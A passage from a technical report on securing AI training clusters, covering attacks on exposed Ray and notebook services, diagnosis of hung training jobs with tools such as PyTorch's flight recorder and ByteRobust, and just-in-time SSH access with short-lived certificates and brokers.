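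The Ray flaw weakens the case for relying on an isolated network, because an attack can enter through a researcher's browser. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) notes that attackers can also use the flaw against Ray servers on nearby machines. A researcher who forwards a production dashboard to a laptop probably creates the same risk, since the dashboard then appears at the laptop's loopback address. Requiring a token stops this attack because the malicious web page can't read the token.

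### Jupyter and other notebooks

Jupyter's defaults are safer than Ray's were, so incidents tend to start after somebody has changed a setting. In July 2025 the security company Aqua described Koske, Linux malware whose operators got in through a misconfigured JupyterLab server. They hid code in pictures of pandas and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on CPUs and GPUs.

Marimo, a newer Python notebook, had a flaw in its built-in terminal, which accepted connections without the login check that protected other parts of the server. In April 2026 the security company Sysdig saw an attacker exploit the flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure and then search for credentials. Weekly patching would have been too slow to prevent this, but a separate login in front of the server would have kept the attacker out.

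### What the intruders did and what they could have taken

Most of the Ray campaigns mined cryptocurrency. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers looked for NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz say rent for $3–4 an hour. They often used only about 60% of a machine so that owners wouldn't notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden program held 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Operators should therefore compare the dashboard with NVIDIA's status command.

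The attackers stole database passwords from job settings and could have taken much more. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials and model weights on compromised machines, and one server was connected to storage containing a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They don't report that anyone copied the weights, and they don't name the victims, so the campaign is evidence of access to valuable models but not of a theft from a leading laboratory.

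Later groups took more interest in data. TeamPCP, which attacked exposed Ray dashboards and other cloud services in December 2025, combined mining with data theft and extortion. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, found that the group's mining appeared to earn little. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a self-spreading program, found in April 2026, that submitted jobs to Ray clusters to collect passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials, and did no mining. On the same attacker's server, SentinelLABS found a second, unrelated set of tools that also looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

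PCPJack searched for Ray inside victims' networks as well as on the internet, so a cluster with no public address was still at risk if PCPJack had infected another machine that could connect to it.

### Finding and closing exposed services

The table lists the services to look for first. Docker's remote interface can start containers with full access to the host. CISA added MLflow, which records training experiments, to its catalogue in the same week as Ray, according to TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026).

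| Service | Usual port | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | 8888 | `--ip=0.0.0.0`, or an empty token or password |
| Ray dashboard and jobs | 8265 | `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`, `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`, or a version before 2.52.0 |
| MLflow | 5000 | `--host 0.0.0.0` with no login |
| Docker remote interface | 2375 | Any listener, since this port normally has no encryption or login |

An operator can then work through six steps:

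1. Make an inventory. `ss -ltnp` lists the ports on which a Linux machine is listening, but on the host it misses containers that have their own network, so run it there too. Search launch scripts, container images and Helm charts for the settings in the table. Saglam also recommends looking for old Ray versions in automated build systems and long-lived notebook environments.

2. Put a gateway with individual logins in front of every service that people need to reach. AWS offers one for Ray dashboards on its HyperPod clusters. It checks the user's identity, confirms that they created the cluster, and issues a short-lived link. An access broker can do the same job while also limiting the purpose and length of the session. Keep the service's own token on as well, in case someone finds a way around the gateway.

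3. Bind anything else to loopback and reach it through an SSH tunnel or `kubectl port-forward`. On a node that several people share, loopback doesn't keep them apart, because any user on the machine can normally connect to it. The token has to do that.

4. Write network rules that let only the gateway connect to these ports from outside the job, and let a job's nodes connect only to each other. Ray doesn't isolate the jobs within one cluster, so people with different clearances need separate Ray clusters. Restrict outbound connections too, which blocks public tunnels. Test the rules from another tenant's container, because some Kubernetes network software ignores them.

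5. Scan every public address the organisation owns from a machine outside its network and VPN, including IPv6 addresses and unusual ports. Repeat the scan on a schedule and after network changes. It won't find a public tunnel, whose web address belongs to the tunnel company, so check the outbound connection logs for those.

6. Keep long-lived credentials out of the notebook's environment variables, files and saved outputs. Give the notebook a short-lived identity that can read only the data it needs. Anyone who breaks in can still use that identity while they are connected, but they get no password that works for months afterwards.

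If the scan finds an open service, closing the port may not remove an intruder. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers added their own SSH keys and a scheduled task that fetched and ran their software every 15 minutes. The operator should disconnect the affected machines, save the job history and process lists, rebuild from a clean image and replace every credential that the service could reach. If a training run was using those machines, the operator should check its latest checkpoint against the logged hashes before resuming the run.

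## Collecting evidence so that nobody has to log in

Closing exposed services keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't reduce how often researchers and engineers need to log in. They often log in to training nodes only because restarting a hung job would erase the evidence of what went wrong. If software saves that evidence before the restart, an engineer can diagnose the hang from files, without a shell on a machine that holds the model weights.

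### PyTorch's flight recorder

The flight recorder is a log of recent collectives that each rank keeps in its node's ordinary memory. It is a fixed-size ring buffer, so once it is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. Pandya and Wang give the default size as 2,000 entries in *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs*. A rank that takes part in 400 collectives per training step would therefore have a record of its last five steps.

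Each entry describes one collective on one rank:

- the group of ranks taking part, and the collective's number within that group;
- the type of operation, such as an all-reduce, which typically adds up numbers from every rank and gives each rank the total;
- the shape and data type of the input and output;
- the state, which shows whether the CPU has only scheduled the collective or the GPU has started or completed it;
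- the call stack at the point where the code requested the collective.

An entry doesn't include the numbers that the ranks exchange, so a copy of the log contains no weights or gradients.

A rank usually saves its log when a collective times out. A watchdog thread in each process checks whether collectives finish within a limit, ten minutes by default. If one doesn't, the rank can write its log to a file before the process ends, but only if `TORCH_NCCL_DUMP_ON_TIMEOUT` is on, and it is off by default. Engineers can also request the log while the job is running, for example over HTTP.

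The stuck rank's log is often the most useful, but that rank may never detect the timeout, because it hasn't joined the collective in which the others are waiting. PyTorch therefore signals a dedicated thread on every rank over a separate network connection. Meta turns the recorder on for all jobs in most of its training systems, and nearly every timeout there produces a full set of logs.

By default, each rank writes its file to `/tmp` on its own node. A file written inside a container may disappear with it, so operators should choose a path on shared storage or add code that sends the log elsewhere.

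### A mismatch among four ranks

PyTorch's analysis program lines up the entries from all ranks by group and number, then looks for differences. Pandya and Wang demonstrate it with a small program in which rank 0 requests one all-reduce too many. They use two ranks, but the method is easier to see with four. Every rank should run four all-reduces on a table of numbers with three rows and four columns. After the second, rank 0 runs an extra one on a 4 × 5 table. If the job hangs at that point, the logs look like this:

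| Number | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed |
| 2 | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed | 3 × 4, completed |
| 3 | 4 × 5, started | 3 × 4, started | 3 × 4, started | 3 × 4, started |
| 4 | 3 × 4, scheduled | 3 × 4, scheduled | 3 × 4, scheduled | 3 × 4, scheduled |
| 5 | 3 × 4, scheduled | No entry | No entry | No entry |

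The first difference is at number 3, where rank 0's table lists the wrong shape, and the call stack in that entry points to the extra line of code. Number 4 looks like a match, but by then rank 0 is one call behind the others. The last row on its own is misleading because it makes ranks 1, 2 and 3 look as if they missed a collective. With only two ranks, the counts can't show which one is wrong. In Pandya and Wang's version, the program reports that rank 1 failed to join, although the mistake is in rank 0's code.

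When a rank is missing, its log ends at the last collective it joined and doesn't show what it did next, so the engineer also needs the stack of the process's main thread. PyTorch's *Debugging Hangs with Flight Recorder Using TorchComms and Debug Server* covers a newer tool that saves both the log and the stack every few seconds. In its example, the collective log lists rank 1 as missing, and the stack shows the line where rank 1 is sleeping. In *Distributed Debug Server*, the developers report tests with simple requests on 100,000 ranks, but they expect large traces to be much slower.

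### What causes Meta's timeouts

Almost all the timeouts that PyTorch's engineers have seen at Meta came from ranks getting out of step, and very few from a collective that was merely slow. Raising the time limit therefore rarely helps. The causes leave different patterns in the logs:

| Cause | Share of timeouts | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A CPU-side task is stuck or slow, or ranks take different paths through the code | More than 60% | A rank is missing, or ranks request different operations |
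| Network or hardware fault | 20–30% | Every rank has started and none has finished, or only some have finished |
| A GPU calculation never ends | Less than 20%, together with the next row | A rank is missing, or ranks are in different states |
| The code passes wrong arguments to a collective | See above | Shapes or data types differ |

A missing rank can have several causes, so the pattern only narrows the search. Engineers recognise a faulty GPU by its repeated failures in unrelated jobs. A researcher who can see only their own job's logs can't do this, even with a shell on the node, so a central team needs to keep records of all jobs.

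Call stacks can distinguish cases that otherwise look identical. In one job at Meta, all the GPUs seemed to be stuck in the same type of operation. The stacks showed that they were in two consecutive operations. Wrong input sizes had let some ranks finish the first and move on while the rest were still waiting in it.

### Finding the first collective to fail

In a large job, each rank belongs to several groups. It may share the calculations for one layer with some ranks and combine gradients with others. A fault in one group soon blocks the rest, and the logs fill with reports of stuck collectives.

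*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how Meta finds the collective where the trouble started. If a rank has one collective running and others queued, Meta assumes that the queued ones are waiting for the running one. Linking all the collectives this way produces a wait-for graph, in which the source of the trouble is a collective that isn't waiting for any other.

Suppose ranks 0 and 1 form group A, ranks 2 and 3 form group B, ranks 0 and 2 form group C, and ranks 1 and 3 form group D. Each rank first runs a collective in A or B, then one in C or D. Rank 3's GPU stops sending data during B's collective. Ranks 0 and 1 finish A's collective, then get stuck in C's and D's. Ranks 2 and 3 are still running B's collective, with C's queued on rank 2 and D's on rank 3, so C and D are both waiting for B. B isn't waiting for any other collective, so the fault must be there.

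The next step is to find the rank. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that builds a second graph, of the GPUs within the blocked collective. In the example, it would show rank 2 waiting for data from rank 3. The tool collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and finishes an analysis in under 5 seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 or more GPUs. The records usually use less than 1 MB of ordinary memory per GPU. An engineer running py-spy across the same job would have to collect and compare tens of thousands of stacks.

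To test the tool's accuracy, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. In the other 2.2% (about 33), it gave a short list of candidates that included the right server, mostly in cases where it was hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. The test jobs used hundreds of GPUs each, so the accuracy figure comes from much smaller jobs than the speed figure. The engineers also chose which failures to cause, and every one made the job hang, so real faults may be harder to locate.

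The method assumes that the job has been stuck long enough for every collective that can finish to have finished, and that a collective that hasn't started on a rank is waiting for the one running there. The second assumption can fail because Meta's communication library doesn't track all the other work on the GPU.

The 2025 paper gives two real examples. In the first, a job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting, and its error logs didn't show why. The analysis identified the first all-reduce that failed, then the first machine that stopped sending data, which had a faulty network card. In the second, the analysis identified a rank that had not joined a collective, and the developer traced this to a bug in the model code.

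### Looking inside a stuck collective

If every rank has joined a collective and none can finish it, a log of calls can't show which rank is at fault. The usual alternative is to attach a GPU debugger. CCL-D, which Gu and colleagues built at Ant Group, avoids the need for a debugger by counting the send and receive steps inside each collective while the job runs.

To diagnose a hang, CCL-D applies three rules in order. If a rank's count of collectives hasn't increased, that rank never joined. If all ranks have joined but some aren't stuck, the ones that aren't stuck probably ran a different operation. If all are stuck, the likely cause is a hardware fault, and CCL-D picks the rank with the fewest completed steps.

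For a slowdown, CCL-D compares how long each rank spends in the collective. It calculates

P = (longest time − shortest time) ÷ (longest time − normal time).

Suppose a collective normally takes 10 milliseconds and the longest time on any rank is now 40. If the shortest is 12, P is (40 − 12) ÷ (40 − 10), or about 0.93. One rank must have arrived late while the others waited, so its calculations or data loading are slow. If the shortest is 37, P is (40 − 37) ÷ (40 − 10), or 0.1. All the ranks then spent a long time in the collective, which suggests slow communication.

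CCL-D takes about six minutes to find a hang, including a five-minute wait to avoid false alarms. Gu and colleagues compare this with an average of 47 hours by hand, but that average covers only four hangs in one month. The average of about two hours on another of the company's clusters, mentioned earlier, is probably a fairer comparison.

CCL-D has run for a year on a cluster of 4,000 GPUs, and Gu and colleagues report an overhead below 1%. They measured the training slowdown only in jobs of 16 to 48 GPUs, where it was at most 0.95%. Jobs that split the model in several ways slowed down more than simpler jobs, so the overhead on the largest runs could be higher.

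ByteDance's *Mycroft* also monitors progress inside collectives. It counts how much data the GPU has made ready, how much the network card has sent, and how much the receiver has confirmed. The fault is probably in the card if data is ready but not being sent, and in the network if the data has been sent but confirmations are late. In November and December 2024, *Mycroft* detected 13,221 interruptions and ran 1,253 analyses, 705 of which pointed to a single network connection. ByteDance can't say how many of these results were right, because nobody knows the true cause of every fault in production.

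### Removing the suspect machines

ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, tries to remove the part of the cluster that probably contains the fault before anyone knows the cause. It checks hardware every 2 to 30 seconds and immediately removes machines with a clear fault. If there is no network traffic for ten minutes, the job may have hung, so ByteRobust uses py-spy to collect stack traces from every machine.

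The 16-machine hang described earlier shows how ByteRobust uses these stacks:

1. It lists the training processes on each machine, including the helpers that load data and save checkpoints.
2. It sorts their stacks into groups with identical text. Machines 0 to 11 form one group, and machines 12 to 15 fall into smaller ones.
3. It treats the largest group, machines 0 to 11, as healthy and the other four as outliers.
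4. It looks for a group of ranks that the outliers share. Machines 12 to 15 hold successive slices of the model, so ByteRobust removes all four and restarts the job on spares.

ByteRobust doesn't establish that machine 15 caused the hang. If it did, three healthy machines leave the job with it.

Removing a group of machines and testing them separately uses less GPU time than keeping the whole job waiting. If ByteRobust removes eight machines from a 9,600-GPU job and seven of them are healthy, testing those seven machines' 56 GPUs for a full day uses 1,344 GPU-hours. Stopping all 9,600 GPUs for ten minutes uses 1,600. ByteRobust also stores backup checkpoint pieces outside the group, so removing all its machines doesn't destroy the only recent copy. But the job needs enough spares to replace the group. In ByteDance's tests, a job on 1,024 machines had four on standby, so removing eight would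 mean waiting for four more.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, Wan and colleagues report how failures ended:

| What resolved the failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Removing machines after live checks | 32.52% |
| Restarting without changes | 22.70% |
| Going back to earlier code | 9.20% |
| Replaying the job on small groups of machines | 1.23% |
| No breakdown given | 34.35% |

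The last row probably consists mostly of machines that failed tests after the job had stopped and groups that ByteRobust removed because of their stacks. More detailed figures from two other production jobs, which used 9,600 GPUs, support this. ByteRobust resolved 249 failures in those jobs, not counting restarts to change code or data. It resolved 199 by automatically removing machines, 24 by stack grouping and 26 by reverting to earlier code. If the 19 jobs were similar, stack grouping would explain about 10 of the missing 34 percentage points. Neither set of figures shows how often an engineer had to log in, and the figures for the two jobs cover only incidents that ByteRobust resolved.

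A quick restart may leave the cause of the failure in place. If a bug in the code made one group of machines behave differently, the new machines will fail as well. When a restart doesn't help, ByteRobust goes back to earlier code, and the team responsible examines the faulty version while training continues. An intermittent fault is harder to deal with, because a restart may appear to fix it.

A restart can also remove evidence of tampering. In the colleagues' account of the ByteDance intern case, someone noticed altered library code inside a container. A system that automatically replaced that container after a hang would have fixed the job and deleted the altered file. Before removing a machine, the operator should therefore save its stacks, its flight recorder log and hashes of its installed code.

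Once a machine has left the job, engineers can examine it with less risk to the model. The operator can save the evidence, clear the weights from the machine's memory and disks, and then let people log in to test the hardware.

### Faults that nobody planned for

Automated diagnosis works best on faults that its designers expected. On a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions. In 37 of them the model's numbers went wrong, and engineers traced these to seven machines. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers identified the machine that held those weights and tested it. The key evidence was in the weights, so a log of collectives could not have replaced it.

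ByteRobust treats the largest group of machines with matching stacks as healthy, which can also be wrong. If 10 of 16 machines are waiting for the same broken storage server, their stacks match, and ByteRobust treats the other six as outliers, though removing them would not help. Operators can guard against this by checking shared services before removing machines.

Research code causes a different problem, because it often behaves in ways that tools weren't designed to handle. For example, an experiment may give some ranks more work on purpose, and a monitor may report them as slow. *Mycroft* has no information about what the code is meant to do, so ByteDance had to make its alarm less sensitive. Bandwidth can fall to 80% of normal when a job deliberately overlaps two kinds of work, so *Mycroft* raises an alarm only when bandwidth halves. This avoids false alarms but misses smaller slowdowns.

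The flight recorder has a similar gap. It logs collectives that go through PyTorch, so it may miss communication that a researcher has written directly for the GPU. PyTorch's developers still have to check that it works with CUDA graphs, which submit many GPU operations as a single unit. Before the real run, a team that uses new communication code should add its own logging and test it by making one rank hang on purpose. If the log doesn't identify that rank, engineers will probably need a live session to diagnose a real hang.

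### What the records reveal and who can collect them

Diagnostic records are much less sensitive than weights, but they aren't harmless. A flight recorder log contains file names, function names and the shapes of the model's data. A reader with enough entries could work out much of the model's structure and how the job divides it among GPUs. Stack traces can reveal more if py-spy is set to print local variables. Operators should leave that option off by default and limit access to the records to people who are allowed to see the training code.

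These records can also be small enough to copy out quickly, but more detailed ones are larger. *NIXT* (2026) analyses timing records from NVIDIA's communication library. Collecting them slowed training by less than 2%, but the largest trace, from a job on 2,048 GPUs, took up 17.7 GB. Copying it out of the cluster at the 1 Mbit/s limit discussed earlier would take 39 hours, or about an hour and a half once *NIXT* has compressed it to 0.67 GB. It makes more sense to analyse such records inside the cluster and send out only the result.

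PyTorch saves flight recorder logs as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a file is loaded. A researcher who controls a job could replace its log with a file that runs commands. If a central service loads logs from every tenant, those commands would run with the service's permissions. The service should load each job's files in a separate container with no credentials or network access, or use a reader that accepts only plain data.

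Operators also have to decide where the collector runs. The flight recorder is part of the training process and needs no special permission, but anyone who controls that process can switch it off or change its entries. Its entries are therefore good evidence of an accident but weak evidence against an insider. A collector outside the process is harder to interfere with, but it may need permission to attach to every rank, which would also let it change the job.

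ByteRobust has even more power than a collector because its central controller can stop jobs, remove machines and change the training code on every machine. An intruder who took over the controller, or an administrator who misused it, could do more damage than an intruder with a shell on a single node. The cluster's list of people with privileged access should therefore include everyone who can change the controller's software or send it commands. PyTorch's debug server also needs protection because it answers HTTP requests on every rank. Its port should accept connections only from the job's own nodes and the service that collects the records.

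## Granting a session for one purpose and a limited time

Even with good diagnostic records, engineers sometimes have to log in, for example when a new kind of fault leaves nothing useful in the flight recorder. The operator can limit this access by granting it just in time, instead of giving engineers standing access that lets them log in whenever they like. With just-in-time access, an engineer requests a session for one job, gets approval, receives a credential and connects, and the permission expires automatically soon afterwards.

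Suppose job 7731, a production run on 40 nodes, hangs at 2 a.m. and its records don't show which rank is stuck. An engineer wants to run py-spy on the nodes before anyone restarts the job.

### The request

A request should specify the job, the reason, the kind of access and the time needed. Naming the job is better than naming the nodes, because a restart can move the job to other machines.

The software company GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow* requires more than a typed reason. The request must include a permanent link, usually to an entry in the company's issue tracker, and the entry must explain why the person needs access now and what they will use it for. Investigators can follow the link months later. The monitoring system can open an entry when it detects the hang, so the engineer doesn't have to write one at 2 a.m.

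People also have to choose a role, a named set of permissions, and many pick a broad one because they know it will work. OpenAI tried to change this with AccessManager, its service for handling access requests. A researcher searches for a resource, and a language model (GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2024 account) suggests roles that give access to it, which steers people towards more specific ones. The model can suggest the wrong role, so a person checks the choice at the request stage, and if the role requires several approvers, they check it again. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often the suggestions are right. Approvers should look hardest for roles that are too broad, because a researcher whose role is too narrow will soon notice and ask again.

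### Who approves at 3 a.m.

AccessManager sends each request to approvers chosen by policy, which can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person. This rule, like Anthropic's two-party authorization, protects the weights only if it also covers shell access. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless the holder renews them.

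Some standing access remained at OpenAI even with AccessManager. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed reducing standing privileges among the changes to the company's research environment.

GitLab's rules show who approves what:

| Systems | Read-only access | Read and write access |
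|---|---|---|
| Non-production | No approval needed | Reliability or database engineers |
| Production | A people manager in engineering or security | Reliability or database engineers |

The requester's manager usually reviews a request for read access to production, though any available engineering manager can do so instead. A manager can tell whether somebody is really working on an incident, but may not know whether a command could damage a training run. Someone who knows the run is a better judge of a request for a shell in a production job, but that person may be asleep when the request comes in, or may be the one making it.

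An operator can have a second engineer on call, or an approver in another time zone, to approve sessions. Both options keep a second person involved, but a small team may not have enough people. The operator can instead approve the on-call engineer in advance. For its just-in-time access service, AWS gives the example of automatically approving members of an on-call group. According to AWS's *Create approval policies for your nodes*, an automatic grant always lasts one hour, while a manual one can last from one to 336 hours (two weeks).

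Pre-approval removes the wait, but anyone who takes over the on-call engineer's account also gets in without a second person noticing. Operators can reduce this risk by taking people out of the group when their shift ends, requiring an open incident on the job, and notifying the rest of the team of every automatic grant.

Automatic approval also suits low-risk reads such as GPU status or a list of processes. It doesn't suit unrestricted use of py-spy, because the permission py-spy needs also allows changes to the job's memory.

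Approval rules can keep people out during an incident. On AWS, if one manual policy covers nodes tagged "Production" and another covers nodes tagged "Database", every request for a node with both tags fails until someone fixes the conflict. If no policy covers a node, nobody can request access to it. Administrators should submit a test request for each type of node before a long run starts.

### Approvals that nobody reads

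ByteDance had 5,506 hangs in three months, or about 60 a day. If each had required a shell and a human decision, the approvers would probably have started approving requests without reading them.

Adding approvers helps less than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer notices a bad request 30% of the time. Two reviewers working independently would catch 51% of bad requests (1 − 0.7²), but if the second trusts the first, the figure stays at 30%. According to AWS's *Create manual approval policies for just-in-time node access*, a policy can have up to five levels of approval with five approvers each. Each level must finish before the next begins, so extra levels also make the engineer wait longer.

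Approval works better when approvers get fewer requests and more information about each one. The approver should see whether the job has really stopped, whether the requester works on it, and whether the session could reach the weights. An operator can check for rubber-stamping by measuring how quickly approvers respond and how often they refuse. The security team can also occasionally submit a request that the approver ought to reject.

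Requiring approval has some value even when the approver is careless, because someone using a stolen account has to give a reason and attract a colleague's attention. It offers much less protection against an insider with a real incident to work on, since the approver can't know what else that person intends to do.

A second person can watch sessions that grant the most powerful access, such as root on a host. Teleport, an open-source access gateway that GitLab also uses, can block a session from starting until a moderator joins, and end or pause it if the moderator leaves. Moderation takes up two people's time, so it makes sense only for rare, high-risk work.

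### How an SSH certificate works

After approval, the engineer needs a credential, traditionally an SSH key pair. The user keeps the private key, and each server stores a copy of the public key in a file called `authorized_keys`. To withdraw access, an administrator has to find and delete every copy, which is easy to get wrong on a thousand nodes. Facebook, now Meta, found that keys nobody recognises can also build up in these files.

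A certificate replaces those copies with a signature. An administrator gives every node the public key of one signing authority, usually called a certificate authority. The process then has four steps:

1. The engineer's machine creates a key pair and sends only the public key to the signing authority.
2. The signing authority checks that the request has approval.
3. It signs the public key together with a list of conditions, and returns the result as a certificate.
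4. When the engineer connects, the node checks the signature and the conditions, and the engineer's machine proves that it holds the private key.

The OpenSSH project, which develops the most widely used SSH software, defines the conditions. A certificate for the hang on job 7731 might contain these:

| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Key ID | `jlee-request-9137` | Links the node's login record to the person and the request |
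| Serial number | 20418 | Identifies this certificate if someone has to revoke it |
| Principals | `job-7731` | The node must accept at least one of these names |
| Valid after, valid before | 02:10, 03:10 | The node refuses logins outside this hour |
| `source-address` | The gateway's address | The certificate is useless from anywhere else |
| `force-command` | A script that collects stacks | The node runs this script whatever the user types |
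| `permit-pty` | Absent | No interactive terminal |
| `permit-agent-forwarding`, `permit-port-forwarding` | Absent | No forwarding of keys or network connections |

For an ordinary shell, the signing authority would leave out `force-command` and include `permit-pty`. OpenSSH treats `source-address` and `force-command` as critical. A server must reject a certificate with a critical condition it doesn't recognise, so an old node can't accidentally ignore a new restriction. The signing tool allows every kind of forwarding by default, as the sample certificate in Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* shows, so an operator has to tell the tool to leave those permissions out.

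Engineers at Facebook could reach production machines only through a bastion host, a guarded server that they logged in to with two-factor authentication. The bastion then requested a certificate listing the zones that the engineer could enter, such as web servers or databases. The company kept these certificates off laptops because it couldn't control everything that people ran on those laptops. Engineers could log in to production machines as root, and each machine's log still showed whose certificate they had used.

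Short-lived certificates are easy to withdraw because they soon expire. If a thief steals a certificate and its private key at a random moment, a one-week certificate has three and a half days left on average, a 24-hour one has 12 hours, and a one-hour one has 30 minutes. To cancel a certificate sooner, the operator has to send a revocation list to every node, which brings back some of the work of deleting keys.

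### Using a broker instead

An access broker can connect a user to a node without giving them the node's credential. The engineer logs in to the broker, which checks the approval and opens the connection. Cloud session managers work this way. AWS (2025) added just-in-time requests to its session manager in April 2025, and the service also covers machines in other clouds and in customers' own data centres. The nodes need no open incoming ports, and users have no SSH keys to manage.

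An identity-aware proxy is a gateway that checks the user's identity, and often their device, before passing on a connection. Some of these proxies don't log in to the node for the user, so the user still needs a key or certificate. Teleport both issues short-lived certificates and sends connections through its own proxy.

| | SSH certificate | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | A key and a certificate that work until they expire | Only a login to the broker |
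| What has to work at login | The node, and the signing authority if the user needs a new certificate | The broker, every time |
| How to end an open session | A separate mechanism on each node | The broker closes the connection |
| Where to set limits on file copying | On every node | In one place |
| What an attacker wants most | The signing key | Control of the broker |

Certificates are more reliable during an outage, because a node can check one without contacting any other system. Facebook chose them partly for this reason, since its engineers might need to log in to repair the service that normally checks logins. A broker gives more control over a session that has already started. Teleport, for example, can block file copying and stop people copying text from its browser terminal.

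A certificate signer can also work with a connection broker, and HashiCorp sells a design that uses a separate product for each. On a large training cluster, the broker can obtain a one-hour certificate and use it on the engineer's behalf without ever giving it to the engineer. The nodes then accept SSH only from the broker's address, so engineers need an emergency way in if the broker fails.

### Ending access when the job ends

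A time limit alone can leave an engineer with access to a node after their job has finished and another team's has started. On Slurm clusters, SchedMD's SSH module can prevent this by ending the session when the job ends.

SchedMD's module checks whether the account that logs in has a job on the node, so a colleague who comes to help under their own account can't get in. A certificate can instead admit them to the account that runs the job, while the key ID records who they are. They shouldn't log in as root, as Facebook's engineers did, because the module always admits root. SchedMD now supports the module only with public-key and password logins. OpenSSH treats a certificate as a kind of public-key login, so the bastion or broker can check the second factor before the signing authority issues the certificate.

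The module doesn't always work as expected. In a 2026 thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, Fritz Ratnasamy, an administrator, described a user who reserved 2 GB of memory, connected over SSH and used 4 GB without an error. The connection also stayed open after the job ended. Other administrators suggested that a standard Linux login module, pam_systemd, was interfering, or that another login rule was admitting the user first. In *slurm_pam_adopt module not working*, Ratnasamy (2025) had reported users logging in to nodes where they had no job, despite settings meant to refuse them.

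The certificate can also be tied to the job. OpenSSH can run a program at each login that lists the names the node will accept, according to Void Linux's *SSHD_CONFIG(5)*. The program could query Slurm for running jobs and return `job-7731` only on the nodes that hold that job. One certificate would then work on all 40 nodes and stop working for new logins when the job ended. The SSH module would still have to close sessions that were already open.

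The operator also has to decide whether a grant stays valid after a job restarts. If each restart gives the job a new number, a grant tied to the old number stops working and the engineer has to request another. Tying the grant to the project would avoid that, but the engineer would keep access to healthy runs after solving the original problem, so the operator would have to rely more on the time limit to end that access.

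On Kubernetes, a shell opened with `kubectl exec` ends when its container stops. Teleport can limit a grant to pods whose names match a pattern, so the permission does not have to cover the team's other jobs.

### Access that outlasts the grant

The expiry of an SSH certificate usually prevents only new logins. The server log in Okta's *SSH to ASA Server Fails with Error Certificate Invalid* shows a machine rejecting an expired certificate before the user logs in. OpenSSH doesn't check the expiry date again once a session is open. An engineer who connects at 03:09 with a certificate that expires at 03:10 could still be connected the next day.

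Brokers can have the same gap. The duration in an AWS manual policy is the period in which a user may start sessions, so the operator also needs to limit how long each session lasts. An AWS approver can revoke an approval at any time, and it is worth testing whether that closes a session already in progress. Teleport can disconnect people when their certificate expires, but the example in its documentation leaves this setting off. Even with it on, some Kubernetes sessions once stayed open after the user's certificate expired. tigrato (2023), in *Fix disconnect_expired_cert when Kube Identity forwarding is used*, traced this to the gateway's own certificate, which lasted much longer than the user's. An operator can find such faults by opening a session with a five-minute certificate and checking whether it closes when the certificate expires.

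An idle timeout ends sessions that people forget to close, but it is harder to set up on a Slurm node. ADMIN Magazine reports that OpenSSH dropped its old method of ending inactive sessions and that the Linux service systemd-logind added a replacement. One administrator in the Slurm thread turns systemd-logind off on compute nodes to stop it interfering with the SSH module, so the replacement isn't available on those nodes. A broker can apply the timeout instead. OpenSSH also has a newer setting, `ChannelTimeout`, but until August 2026 it had no effect in rules written for particular users or groups.

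Forwarding an SSH agent can extend a session's reach to other machines. The agent is a program that holds a user's private keys and signs login requests with them. An engineer who forwards it to a node can log in from there to other machines without copying a key, but anyone with root on the node can also use the agent for as long as the connection lasts. OpenSSH 10.5 fixed a flaw that let remote machines use keys that their owners had restricted to certain destinations (OpenSSH, 2026). It is safer to forbid agent forwarding and have the bastion or broker open each connection separately. OpenSSH also now removes a certificate from an agent five minutes after the certificate expires (Maste, 2026).

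Background processes can keep running after the user disconnects. Slurm ends them when the job ends, but a training job may run for two months after a one-hour grant expires. The operator can place each session's processes in their own control group, a Linux feature for managing a set of processes together, and kill the whole group at expiry. This won't remove a key the user may have added to `authorized_keys`, cancel a task they scheduled or invalidate a copy of the job's access token. The operator should therefore configure nodes to ignore keys that users install themselves, and turn off scheduled tasks for the accounts that run training jobs.

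### Protecting the signing authority

Anyone who obtains the signing key can issue a certificate for any account on any node that trusts it, and no approver will see a request. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing its key, makes the key much harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the signing service can still use the module to sign certificates. The service should therefore run on its own machines, and a separate system should hold the record of approvals and compare it with the certificates issued.

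Comparing login records with the signing authority's records provides another check. If a node accepted a certificate that the authority has no record of issuing, someone probably forged it. The comparison should include the user's public key as well as the serial number, because a forger can copy the number from a genuine certificate.

Replacing a stolen signing key is harder for SSH than for encrypted websites. CCAT, an astronomy project, uses two levels of signing authority and two hardware modules for its private certificates. With two levels, the top-level key can stay offline and authorise a new lower-level key after a theft. OpenSSH doesn't support such chains, so each node has to trust the signing key directly, and replacing that key means updating every node. Operators should rehearse the replacement, and use different keys for development and production so that one stolen key doesn't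 give access to both.

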